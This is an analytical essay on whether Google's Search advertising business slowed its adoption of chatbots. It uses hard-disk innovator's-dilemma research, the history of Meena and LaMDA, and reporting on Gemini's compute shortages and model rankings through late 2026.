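Studies of competition and innovation have produced mixed results, as the conflicting theories would suggest. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, attributed this partly to differences between industries and partly to poor data. The hard disk industry offers an unusually good test because it changed formats several times and a trade publication tracked almost every firm. Mitsuru Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used those records to study why established makers moved to new formats later than newcomers. He found that cannibalisation could explain at least 57% of the gap.

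Igami (2013), a working paper of the same title, described the data and method in detail and gave a slightly lower estimate of 51%. Igami copied 1,378 entries by hand from the annual DISK/TREND reports, with each entry covering one firm in one year. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next format, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. His main analysis focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers.

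Igami estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes as prices and storage capacities changed. From this he could calculate how many old drives a firm would stop selling if it launched a new one. He then worked out production costs and used them to find the profit each firm would make with any given number of competitors. In his model, an incumbent with only the old drive decides each year whether to leave the industry, carry on as before or pay to adopt the new drive. He looked for the adoption costs that best explained the choices firms had actually made.

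He then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into a division that made old drives and an independent venture that could make new ones. The gap in adoption between entrants and incumbents fell from about 10 percentage points to about 5. To remove pre-emption, the wish to enter before rivals do, he had firms ignore the effect of their own decisions on the rest of the industry, and the gap became 59% wider. Pre-emption therefore sped up incumbents' adoption about as much as cannibalisation slowed it.

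Incumbents' motive to pre-empt rivals was strong only briefly. In the estimated model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new 3.5-inch drive in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms already made these drives, so another would have had little to gain.

Igami also found that adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost entrants. That seems to rule out the usual explanation that old companies are too clumsy to build the new product. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami acknowledges that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself. When he set the two groups' costs equal, the incumbents' delay became several times worse.

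An important limitation for Google is that Igami's model assumes firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs and had accurate expectations of how rivals would behave. His incumbents never get p wrong, so they cannot be complacent in the sense of the illustration above. He shows that a well-informed company can be slow simply because it is protecting a good business, but he cannot show how often real managers were also mistaken. His 57% figure also does not carry over to search advertising, which is a very different business.

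### How an AI answer affects search advertising

Advertisers mostly pay Google when somebody clicks on an ad, so revenue from search ads is the number of searches times the number of paid clicks per search times the average price of a click. An AI answer can change all three factors.

Someone comparing travel insurance might once have run five searches, each with ads at the top, and clicked on two of the ads. If Google now writes a good comparison of the policies, she may stop after one search without clicking on anything, and if the answer has no links, she has nothing to click on. But good answers can also increase ad revenue. People who get them may search more often, and an insurer may pay more for a click from someone who already knows which policy she wants, because she is a better customer.

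Many searches carry no ads, so answering a question about the date of a battle costs Google no advertising revenue. Google can also choose which searches get an AI answer and where the ads go around it, which a chatbot company with no search page cannot do. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse for a similar reason when a monopolist adds a new product alongside an old one. The monopolist can set the two prices together, and in the paper's model it has more to gain than a newcomer if the new product is better. Google doesn't charge its users, but it can use page layout in much the same way.

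Computing costs once looked like a second reason to hold back. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google and OpenAI don't publish the cost of an average answer, but a rough calculation shows why the expense was worrying. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, so at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, each search brings in five cents at most. Sam Altman put the cost of an early ChatGPT conversation at a "few cents", which could have used up most of that revenue.

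Cost is now a much smaller problem for short answers. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, 33 times less than a year earlier. In 2009, it estimated that a search used 0.3 watt-hours. Energy is only part of the cost, and a search today surely uses less than it did in 2009, so the two still don't cost the same. But a short answer probably now costs well below the value of the advertising around it. Long tasks can still cost more than an ordinary ad click would cover. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cost $6.86 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests.

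Google also loses ad clicks when people move from Search to an assistant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a question earns Google 5 cents in ads on the search page and 1 cent, mostly from subscriptions, in an assistant without ads. Google gains 1 cent by answering a question in Gemini if the person would otherwise have taken it to ChatGPT, but loses 4 cents if they would have stayed with Search. Moving people to the assistant is therefore profitable only if more than 80% of their questions were going to leave Search anyway. If the assistant earned 3 cents per question, that threshold would fall to 40%, so a company in Google's position has a strong reason to find a way to put ads in its AI answers before it moves people to the assistant.

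### The case that Google will not risk Search

Pedro Dias (2026) draws on 20 years of working in search to make a version of this argument in *Nothing is on Fire at Google*. He had long expected Google to win the AI race but changed his mind in September. He now argues that Google lacks the motive and the nerve to build the product most likely to take business from Search, because Search still makes so much money. He does not predict that Google will collapse.

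Dias describes that product as an assistant that finishes the job without ever showing a page of results. It might compare contracts or book a trip, and nobody would click on an ad. Google has instead put its AI inside the results page, with AI Overviews at the top, AI Mode alongside, and ads moving into both. He thinks this protects Search rather than replacing it, and is too profitable for Google to want anything else. He sees the same preference for safe income in Google's decision to rent scarce chips to Anthropic while its own coding models were short of them.

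The exception, in his account, is when the incumbent is afraid. Google moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared, but "nobody declares a code red when Search revenue is up 17%", he writes in the version republished by Search Engine Journal. This is close to the worked example, in that Google's effort rises and falls with its estimate of p. Strong quarterly results could keep that estimate too low, because people can start taking their questions elsewhere well before advertisers cut their budgets.

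Dias's comparison with Microsoft is less persuasive. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, ahead of Google, and had Windows to promote it. Bing still has only 4.5% of worldwide searches, according to figures Dias cites from the web-traffic firm StatCounter. That is good evidence that distribution is not enough. But Microsoft was, if anything, the entrant in search and had very little search revenue to protect, so cannibalisation can't explain Bing's failure.

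### The evidence that Google is already changing Search

Google has taken larger risks with its main business than Dias's argument suggests. It put AI-written answers above its own results and ads before it could know how they would affect clicks, then offered AI Mode, which replaces much of the results page with a conversation. Dias himself reports that AI Mode has passed a billion monthly users. A company determined to protect Search above all else would have kept AI Mode as a small experiment.

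Google's search revenue meanwhile rose by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion, and by 12% in the third. Sundar Pichai credits the AI features with increasing the number of searches, which by October was growing faster than at any time in five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and follow-up questions in AI Mode could inflate the count if Google treats each one as a new search. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a large loss of users to chatbots.

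Google is also building up the Gemini app, which competes with its own results page. Dias calls the app's growth the strongest point against his argument. In Comscore's panel of American users, Gemini's share of prompts to AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. These figures reflect deliberate use, since people had to open Gemini and type something. Dias's complaint that Google was furthest behind in assistants that do whole jobs also soon became outdated, because Neon roughly matched the best Claude models on coding tests less than two months later.

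None of this quite refutes Dias, because AI answers and Search revenue have grown together and Google has not yet had to choose between them. Dias says two things would change his mind. One is a Gemini product that completes whole tasks with no results page or ad slot and that Google promotes as hard as AI Mode. The other is an earnings call on which Google presents the loss of searches to that product as good news. In October Pichai was still presenting growth in searches as good news, so Google has not passed the second test. That test is demanding, though, because a company that could keep both businesses would have no reason to try to pass it.

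Dias is probably right that the profits from Search make Google less eager than OpenAI to build an assistant without ads. But he goes too far when he says that every incentive inside Google discourages building one. Once customers can go elsewhere, Google also has an incentive to keep them, even at a lower profit.

### What slower growth in ad clicks can tell us

The clearest warning for Google so far is the slowdown in paid clicks, which grew by 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months of 2026. These figures imply growth of roughly 12% or 13% in the first half of the year. Rijo reports that the average price of a click rose by 4% in both the third quarter and the nine-month period. The increases in clicks and price account for almost exactly the 12% growth in Search revenue, so revenue growth slowed because of clicks, not prices.

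This counts a little against the idea that demand for advertising was simply weak that quarter, because advertisers bid for their places on the page and weak demand would normally lower the price of a click. Search revenue also barely rose between the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas, judging by its annual growth rates, it rose by about $2.5 billion between the same quarters of 2025.

But clicks were still rising, so the slowdown does not show that Google's advertising is shrinking. Nor does it show that AI answers caused the slowdown, because Alphabet's count of paid clicks also covers ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and a change in any of those would affect the total. If searches grew by more than 8%, paid clicks per search must have fallen, but even that would not prove that AI answers had taken clicks from ads. AI Mode may attract long questions that people would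 never have typed into the old search box and that never had ads beside them. Those questions would lower the average without reducing the number of paid clicks.

The sharper fall was on other companies' websites and apps, where Google showed 14% fewer ads than a year earlier. People who read an AI answer may no longer be visiting the pages it drew on, although the business of placing ads on websites could be shrinking for other reasons. Each thousand ads brought in 14% more, so Google lost only about 2% of its revenue from them. A publisher whose readers had stopped coming would have lost far more, which suggests that some of the cost of replacing the results page may fall on companies other than Google.

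## Why Google held back its chatbot before ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and its executives turned down several requests to release it. They may have been protecting Search, but people who were there also mention safety, slow decisions and a failure to see what the product was for. Most of these people gave their accounts after ChatGPT had succeeded, when they had reason to defend themselves.

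### From Meena to LaMDA

The fullest account of these years is a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It traces the chatbot to a side project, at first called Meena, that YouTube engineer Daniel De Freitas started around 2018. He wanted a program that could hold a convincing conversation. Some colleagues were nervous because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

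Google first described Meena publicly in a 2020 paper, where it said the chatbot's training data included 40 billion words of social-media conversation. The team wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, an earlier text generator. It gave a version to researchers but at first withheld it from the public for fear of mass-produced deception. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, they said Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees objected to a military contract.

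Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, and gave it more data and compute. Shazeer and De Freitas told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet. They asked Google to let outside researchers use LaMDA and to build it into the voice helper Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked Google to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not open it to the public.

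A dispute over the risks of language models made the subject more sensitive. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on those risks and then complaining about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference in May 2021 by showing two prerecorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

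By then De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated. Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots play well-known figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, says the company considered a release again in 2022. By his account, Google planned to release a version at its May conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year and says his concerns had no merit, so he is not a neutral source. At the conference, Google instead announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios starting in August. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November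 30, and anyone with an account could ask it almost anything.

### Why the same mistake costs Google more

About a week later, Google employees asked Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI division, whether the company had missed an opportunity. Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the two executives worried that a chatbot's errors would make people trust Google's other products less.

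A hypothetical example shows how this could lead two sensible companies to opposite decisions. Suppose Google and a start-up have identical chatbots with the same faults. Releasing a year early is worth $200 million to either company but carries a 10% chance of a serious scandal. Google's search business then brought in about $149 billion a year in revenue, according to Deccan Herald. If a scandal cost Google 2% of that, it would lose about $3 billion. Its expected loss is therefore about $300 million, which is more than the $200 million gain, so it should wait. A start-up with $30 million of business at risk has an expected loss of at most $3 million, so it should release the chatbot.

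Users were also more likely to blame Google for its own answers than for what they found on other people's websites. Julia Love and Davey Alba give an example in a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek story, reposted on the forum Administrata. In 2012 Google was preparing the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that lets the search engine answer some questions directly. A former employee says the team had measured its accuracy at more than 95%, but executives refused to approve it after it made a mistake in an internal presentation. Engineers improved it, and Google released it later that year. Arvind Jain, a former senior engineer, called this problem the burden of "Google speaks the truth".

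OpenAI had no such burden. Its chatbot was a novelty, and people forgave mistakes that they might not have forgiven in a search engine.

Reputational risk and cannibalisation could both reduce Google's search revenue, but they are different risks. A chatbot that made offensive remarks could hurt Google even if nobody used it in place of search, while an accurate one could replace many searches. Reputational risk gives a well-known company a selfish reason to protect its users, but it can also lead the company to hold back a product whose mistakes would be more embarrassing than harmful.

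### Four explanations for the delay

Each of the main explanations implies something different about how Google should have behaved before and after ChatGPT.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Caution over quality and safety | Google tries restricted versions, works on the faults and releases the chatbot once it has fixed them |
| Fear for Search revenue | Resistance is strongest where a chatbot would replace the results page, even if its answers are accurate |
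| Slow internal review | Projects stall even when senior leaders want them |
| Failure to foresee demand | Google gives the chatbot a low priority, then changes course quickly when a rival's succeeds |

Pichai gave the first explanation in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. He said that Google had thought of the same product as ChatGPT, but that the version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google had no version that had completed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. He added that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given Google a higher standard for what it would release.

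Some of Google's behaviour before ChatGPT supports him. Two of its vice presidents wrote in 2021 that minimising the risks of technologies like LaMDA was their highest priority, long before Google had any delay to justify. AI Test Kitchen was also the kind of restricted trial that a cautious company would run. Google's caution came to seem more reasonable in February 2023, when Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing replies.

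But Pichai's account of why LaMDA was unready doesn't fully explain why Google had not made it ready in the more than two years after the Meena paper. In September 2022, DeepMind, then a separate laboratory within Alphabet, described Sparrow, a research chatbot trained with human feedback, so the method was available to Alphabet.

Google's actions after ChatGPT are even harder to reconcile with a fixed standard for release. It announced a chatbot based on LaMDA 68 days after OpenAI's launch and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. In April 2023 Pichai told the television programme 60 Minutes that no one had yet solved hallucination, the tendency of these models to state plausible falsehoods, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google says it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and it did start with a small group of testers, but its standard seems to have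 changed more in those ten weeks than the model did.

The best evidence that Google feared for its revenue comes from inside Search. In 2021 the search team proposed that a chatbot greet visitors on the results page and answer their questions. Love and Alba report, from a former employee with direct knowledge of the discussions, that managers bristled at the idea. They doubted that the AI was accurate enough, and even a flawless version threatened the business of placing ads among links. In Bloomberg's podcast about the story, *Googling in the ChatGPT Era*, one of the reporters says that engineers and leaders did not want to mess with a "money making machine". Google had faced the same question with voice search a few years earlier, and a manager remembers people asking how they could possibly put an ad on it.

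Documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google also show how closely managers watched the number of searches. In early 2019 Google feared it would miss its quarterly target for search revenue, so it declared a "Code Yellow" and reassigned engineers to find out why searches had slowed. Ben Gomes, who then ran Search, complained in an email that "we are getting too involved with ads". Unlike most of the testimony, the email predates ChatGPT and so is free of hindsight about it, but it does not mention chatbots.

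Fear of losing revenue cannot explain every refusal. Executives also refused to let a few outside researchers use Meena, although doing so would have lost Google almost no ad clicks. Nemade's account, that they objected over safety and fairness, fits that decision better. The proposal to put a chatbot on the results page threatened advertising much more directly.

Many anecdotes describe Google's slowness. Search engineers who wanted to add a feature that slowed page loading first had to cut loading time elsewhere. A former manager says that in 2020 a vice president let dozens of engineers keep working on a project he never intended to release, so that they would have something to show their bosses at the end of the year. In 2021 Manu Cornet, a search engineer who drew cartoons about the company, depicted it as a huge ship with a patched-up hull and a captain who blames the rowers for "poor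 execution speed".

Slow procedures were probably not why Google held LaMDA back, though. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews over the years, but it also had Pichai's personal attention. Executives repeatedly considered releasing it and decided against it. When they wanted a chatbot in early 2023, Google produced one within weeks.

Dean is the main source for the idea that Google failed to foresee demand. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", where the aim is to be right every time, and that the models fell far short of that. He said the company "didn't quite appreciate" how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. He also mentioned offensive answers and other safety problems, so his account overlaps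 with Pichai's.

Google had some evidence of this demand. Dean recalled that during the pandemic many employees, stuck at home, enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. Their enjoyment of an unreliable chatbot ought to have suggested that people might want one that wasn't always right. Shazeer and De Freitas had also predicted a large market, so it was mainly their bosses who failed to foresee it. In the same interview, Shazeer said that "we did need to see the size of the opportunity", often through what other companies were doing. But he was answering a question about whether Google regretted publishing the transformer paper, not explaining why it held LaMDA back.

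The managers' mistake was easy to make. Elad Gil, an investor who joined the Cheeky Pint conversation, remembered ChatGPT's release as "a little bit of a buried launch", which suggests that OpenAI did not expect a sensation either. Pichai said, "Maybe there was a signal we were missing." He thought OpenAI might have had an advantage from its work on coding with GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, because each new model's progress was easier to see in code than in ordinary writing.

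The witnesses' interests bias their accounts in different ways. Pichai has to defend his record as chief executive. He sounded more regretful in a 2023 interview quoted in The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, where he said that "you always wish you had done it." De Freitas and Shazeer were starting a company that depended on Google having been too timid, and by 2025 Shazeer was working for Google again. Many of the former employees are anonymous.

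Pichai's and Dean's explanations are more convincing together than separately. Google judged a conversational product by the standards of a search engine, found real faults, and saw little risk in waiting because it did not expect a rival to succeed with similar faults. This resembles the organisational filters that Chandy and Tellis describe. Google was probably even more reluctant to put a chatbot near its search results page because it feared for its advertising business.

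### What Google did after ChatGPT

Google reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, treating ChatGPT as a threat to Search. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019, but they came back for several meetings that month. They reviewed Google's plans for AI products and approved proposals to add more chatbot features to Search, Deccan Herald reported. Google also moved more than 1,000 engineers, about a fifth of those working on Search, to generative AI, though a former employee told Love and Alba that the engineers' orders were vague.

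According to press reports in January 2023, Google also set up a fast track called Green Lane, which pushed the staff who check whether AI is fair and ethical to approve products sooner. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Both changes are what we would expect from the reputational calculation. An expected loss of $300 million outweighs a $200 million benefit from an early release, but a company should accept that loss if the benefit rises to $1 billion because a rival is winning customers. ChatGPT may also have reduced the expected loss by teaching people to expect mistakes from chatbots.

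Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google opened Bard first to "trusted testers" and promised a wider release within weeks. Google's launch material included a sample answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004.

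After the error became public on February 8, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, erasing about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors, but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably. This difference is consistent with the asymmetry Dean had described two months earlier, but investors were also reacting to Microsoft's challenge and to an unimpressive Google event in Paris that same day, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss the error caused.

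Google's haste affected its treatment of website owners as well as its fact-checking. Its executives had insisted that AI answers in Search should avoid upsetting these owners, in part by linking to sources. But the search features Google showed in February had no such links, as Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* pointed out.

Google then tried to separate its chatbot from Search, whose reputation was at risk. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the head of Bard assured employees it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Bard could then be useful without being right every time, a possibility Dean later said Google should have recognized from the start. Google could have drawn the same distinction in 2021 and released LaMDA as an experiment under a separate name, although many people would still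 have blamed Google for LaMDA's responses.

The loss of trust in Search that Google feared is hard to see in its later results. In May 2024, AI Overviews told some people to put glue on pizza, and screenshots spread widely, but search revenue kept growing. Executives may therefore have overestimated the lasting harm from a foolish answer. However, the public would have been less forgiving in 2021, before ChatGPT had made such answers familiar.

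## How chips, staff and authority shaped Google's place at the frontier, 2023 to 2026

Bard gave Google a public chatbot, but the company still had no model as good as OpenAI's, and its best researchers were split between two laboratories. Google Brain had developed inside the company in California, while DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in 2014 and left with considerable independence. In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and assigned the new laboratory to build Gemini.

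Brain and DeepMind had allocated their chips very differently. Brain gave each researcher credits to spend in an internal market, where the price of computing time varied with demand. Some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. DeepMind had a more top-down structure, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times that draws mostly on former Google researchers.

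A market for chips suits many small experiments, but training one very large model means taking chips from many people at once. Google was willing to do that after the merger. Andrew Dai, then a Google researcher, says that a big training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work.

### First, tenth and first again

Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that it beat OpenAI's top models on several important benchmarks. Two weeks later, Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Google had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. In February 2026, Google's updated model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index,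 according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Google then went more than seven months without a new large model. It sells Gemini in several sizes, including Flash, which is small, fast and cheap, and Pro, the flagship. Pichai had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. It was still in testing in July, and Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" in early September, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. The next large model Google released was Gemini 4 Argon. Google seems to have cancelled 3.5 Pro in favour of the new generation, though the delay is much better documented than any decision to drop it.

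Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. This is plausible because Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 11 points higher than the old flagship, 3.1 Pro Preview, on the Artificial Analysis index in September. A new Pro model therefore had to beat the smaller Flash model by enough to justify a much higher running cost.

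| Date | Google model | Standing in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Ahead of OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | First on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| September 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| October 28, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
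| November 18, 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 53, up 23 points from 3.1 Pro Preview, which put Google back among the top three laboratories. But Oreskovic reports that two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores at the expense of practical use, and that some Google employees thought Argon might be too large to run cheaply.

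Carbon's results, four weeks later, were stronger. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that it scored 59 and came first on four of the index's nine tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that it led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point. Carbon was much less likely to make up an answer when it lacked one, with a hallucination rate of 11%, against 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It was three points behind Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and models from Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI beat it at office work.

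Artificial Analysis had changed its index the day before. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, noted that the new version contains many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which favour expensive American models. It added that Chinese open models had dropped sharply overnight. But the change to the index can't explain why Carbon beat other expensive American models. Carbon also scored nine points more than Argon on the same version, so Google had made real progress in a month.

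Google's Carbon held the top ranking for at most eight days after its public release. It did not reach the public until November 10, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), and by November 18 OpenAI and Anthropic each had a higher-scoring model.

### What Reuters heard inside Google

In August 2026, after Google missed its date for 3.5 Pro and before Argon arrived, Reuters published an investigation into why Google had fallen behind. The Business Times reprinted it on August 13 as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), and The Indian Express also carried it. Reuters spoke to seven anonymous sources who knew about Gemini's development. Four said that Google lagged because of the same lasting structural problems that had first put it behind.

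In their account, Google was short of computing power, its many project leaders disagreed about how to use it, and its bureaucracy made it slower than rivals to release models. Google declined to comment on these claims or to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement, the changes at DeepMind and the worries of its staff.

Reuters cites only four people and does not say what jobs they held or whether they had lost influence in that month's reorganisation, but some of their account matches what named people told Bloomberg in May.

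### Why chips run short at a company that makes them

Even Google's own researchers have to queue for TPUs. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg. Search uses them to write its AI answers, Google Cloud rents them to customers, and DeepMind trains and tests models on them. Customer demand rose quickly in early 2026, when Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracted work it has yet to deliver, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Pichai said the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

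Dai told Bloomberg that in the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals' models could tell. He wanted to build an AI that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google, so he left and founded a start-up called Elorian. Anna Goldie left to found Ricursive Intelligence even though Google offered her more computing power to stay. She says she has since found about as much outside Google, and adds, "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission".

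A research project costs about as much at a start-up as at Google, because Google gives up the rent a customer would have paid for the chips and a start-up has to pay for its own. The project is more likely to get funding outside Google because more people can approve it. Suppose that one in five people with money to spend would back an unusual idea. If a single committee at Google decides, the idea has a 20% chance of being funded. A founder who can ask ten investors, each of whom decides independently, has an 89% chance of finding at least one backer. Many of the ideas funded this way will be bad, and Google is not foolish to turn most of them down.

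These stories are also weaker evidence about Gemini than they first appear, because Dai and Goldie wanted chips for their own projects, and Google was short of chips for those partly because it was giving them to Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, says researchers were under pressure to join the main effort, because those who did got computing power, promotion and a share in "the glory of the big training run", while others might get no chips at all. Dai says that people who want more chips now pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini. A company that behaves like this is concentrating on the frontier and giving less support to research on what comes after it.

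Ioannis Antonoglou's complaint is more damaging because it concerns Gemini itself. He worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and later on Gemini. He thought Google gave too little computing power to post-training, when developers refine a trained model for particular kinds of work, such as law or programming. He and a colleague left in 2024 because they expected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, to be the next big advance and were not sure Google would agree. Reinforcement learning later became central to the leading models, especially in coding.

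Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing power to its top priorities. Pichai has said the company's leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. Most of the researchers Bloomberg names have gone to start-ups that compete with Google for staff, so they have a reason to make independence sound attractive. But Google's answer is too general to contradict the researchers' specific claims, such as Dai's account of the pause in 2024.

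Scarce chips may also have influenced which models Google improved. A Flash model takes less computing power to modify than a Pro model. According to people cited by the Wall Street Journal, this lets several teams try different approaches at once. Flash was also the model customers were buying, and Pichai called it Google's "workhorse". In the second quarter, traffic from businesses and programmers to Google's models grew from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). Shao points out that this demand gave Google a commercial reason to keep working on Flash. Christensen and Bower's disk-drive makers had a similar reason to keep improving the drives their customers already bought, although Google's customers wanted the smaller product.

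### Many leaders and too little for coding

Two of the people who spoke to Reuters said disagreements among Gemini's project leaders and the shortage of chips had left coding and other critical areas with fewer resources. Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer jointly led Gemini's technical work, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, oversaw model development. Hassabis ran the laboratory, though two sources said he had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Some of these leaders worked in London and others in California.

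Reuters' sources do not describe any particular meeting or vote, but such an arrangement could leave a new priority short of chips. More chips for coding mean fewer for video, science or the next large training run. The leader of each of those projects would lose chips immediately in return for a share in a benefit that might arrive next year. If they all have to agree, they are likely to settle on a small increase for coding and small cuts for everyone else, so coding could end up with too little even if they all think it is important.

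The shortage mattered more in coding than it would have in most other fields. Coding tools were earning Anthropic a lot of revenue. A model that programs well can also help its developer build the next one, so a laboratory with a weak coding model does its research more slowly.

Google had begun to respond before the Reuters investigation appeared. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had been directing more researchers' time and computing power to coding since the start of 2026. The Information reported that by April Google had a special coding team, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. In an internal memo, Brin urged DeepMind to close its gap with rivals and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. He also told a meeting of hundreds of employees in April to move faster, after Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model.

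Brin has no executive title, but one person told Reuters that he used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards certain areas, above all recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself). His involvement supports the sources' complaint, because Google would have needed him less if Gemini's leaders had been able to agree on coding by themselves. It is an imperfect remedy, though, since a founder who can redirect chips without being responsible for the budget is in some ways one more leader the others have to satisfy.

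### Waiting for every product to be ready

All four sources who blamed structural problems said bureaucracy slowed Google's releases. They did not say exactly how, but Google's range of products is one possible explanation. OpenAI can put a new model into ChatGPT and its service for programmers and be largely done. Google may want the same model in Search, the Gemini app, its office software and its cloud service, each of which has its own engineers, tests and customers.

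Google released Gemini 3 with several new products, including an agent for sorting email and a coding tool. Kavukcuoglu told Albergotti approvingly that the teams worked so closely that when the model was finished, "we are actually ready to release something together". Customers benefit when everything works on the first day, but a joint release has to wait for the slowest team. If eight products each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on the planned date, the chance that all eight are ready is 43%.

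The record for 2026 supports this explanation less than the other two. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, which would have been hard if the release process were the main obstacle. It held back 3.5 Pro because of the model's performance. Two people told Reuters that internal tests had shown it still behind its rivals in areas such as coding, which fits the Journal's report about discarded candidates. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have held back such a model too.

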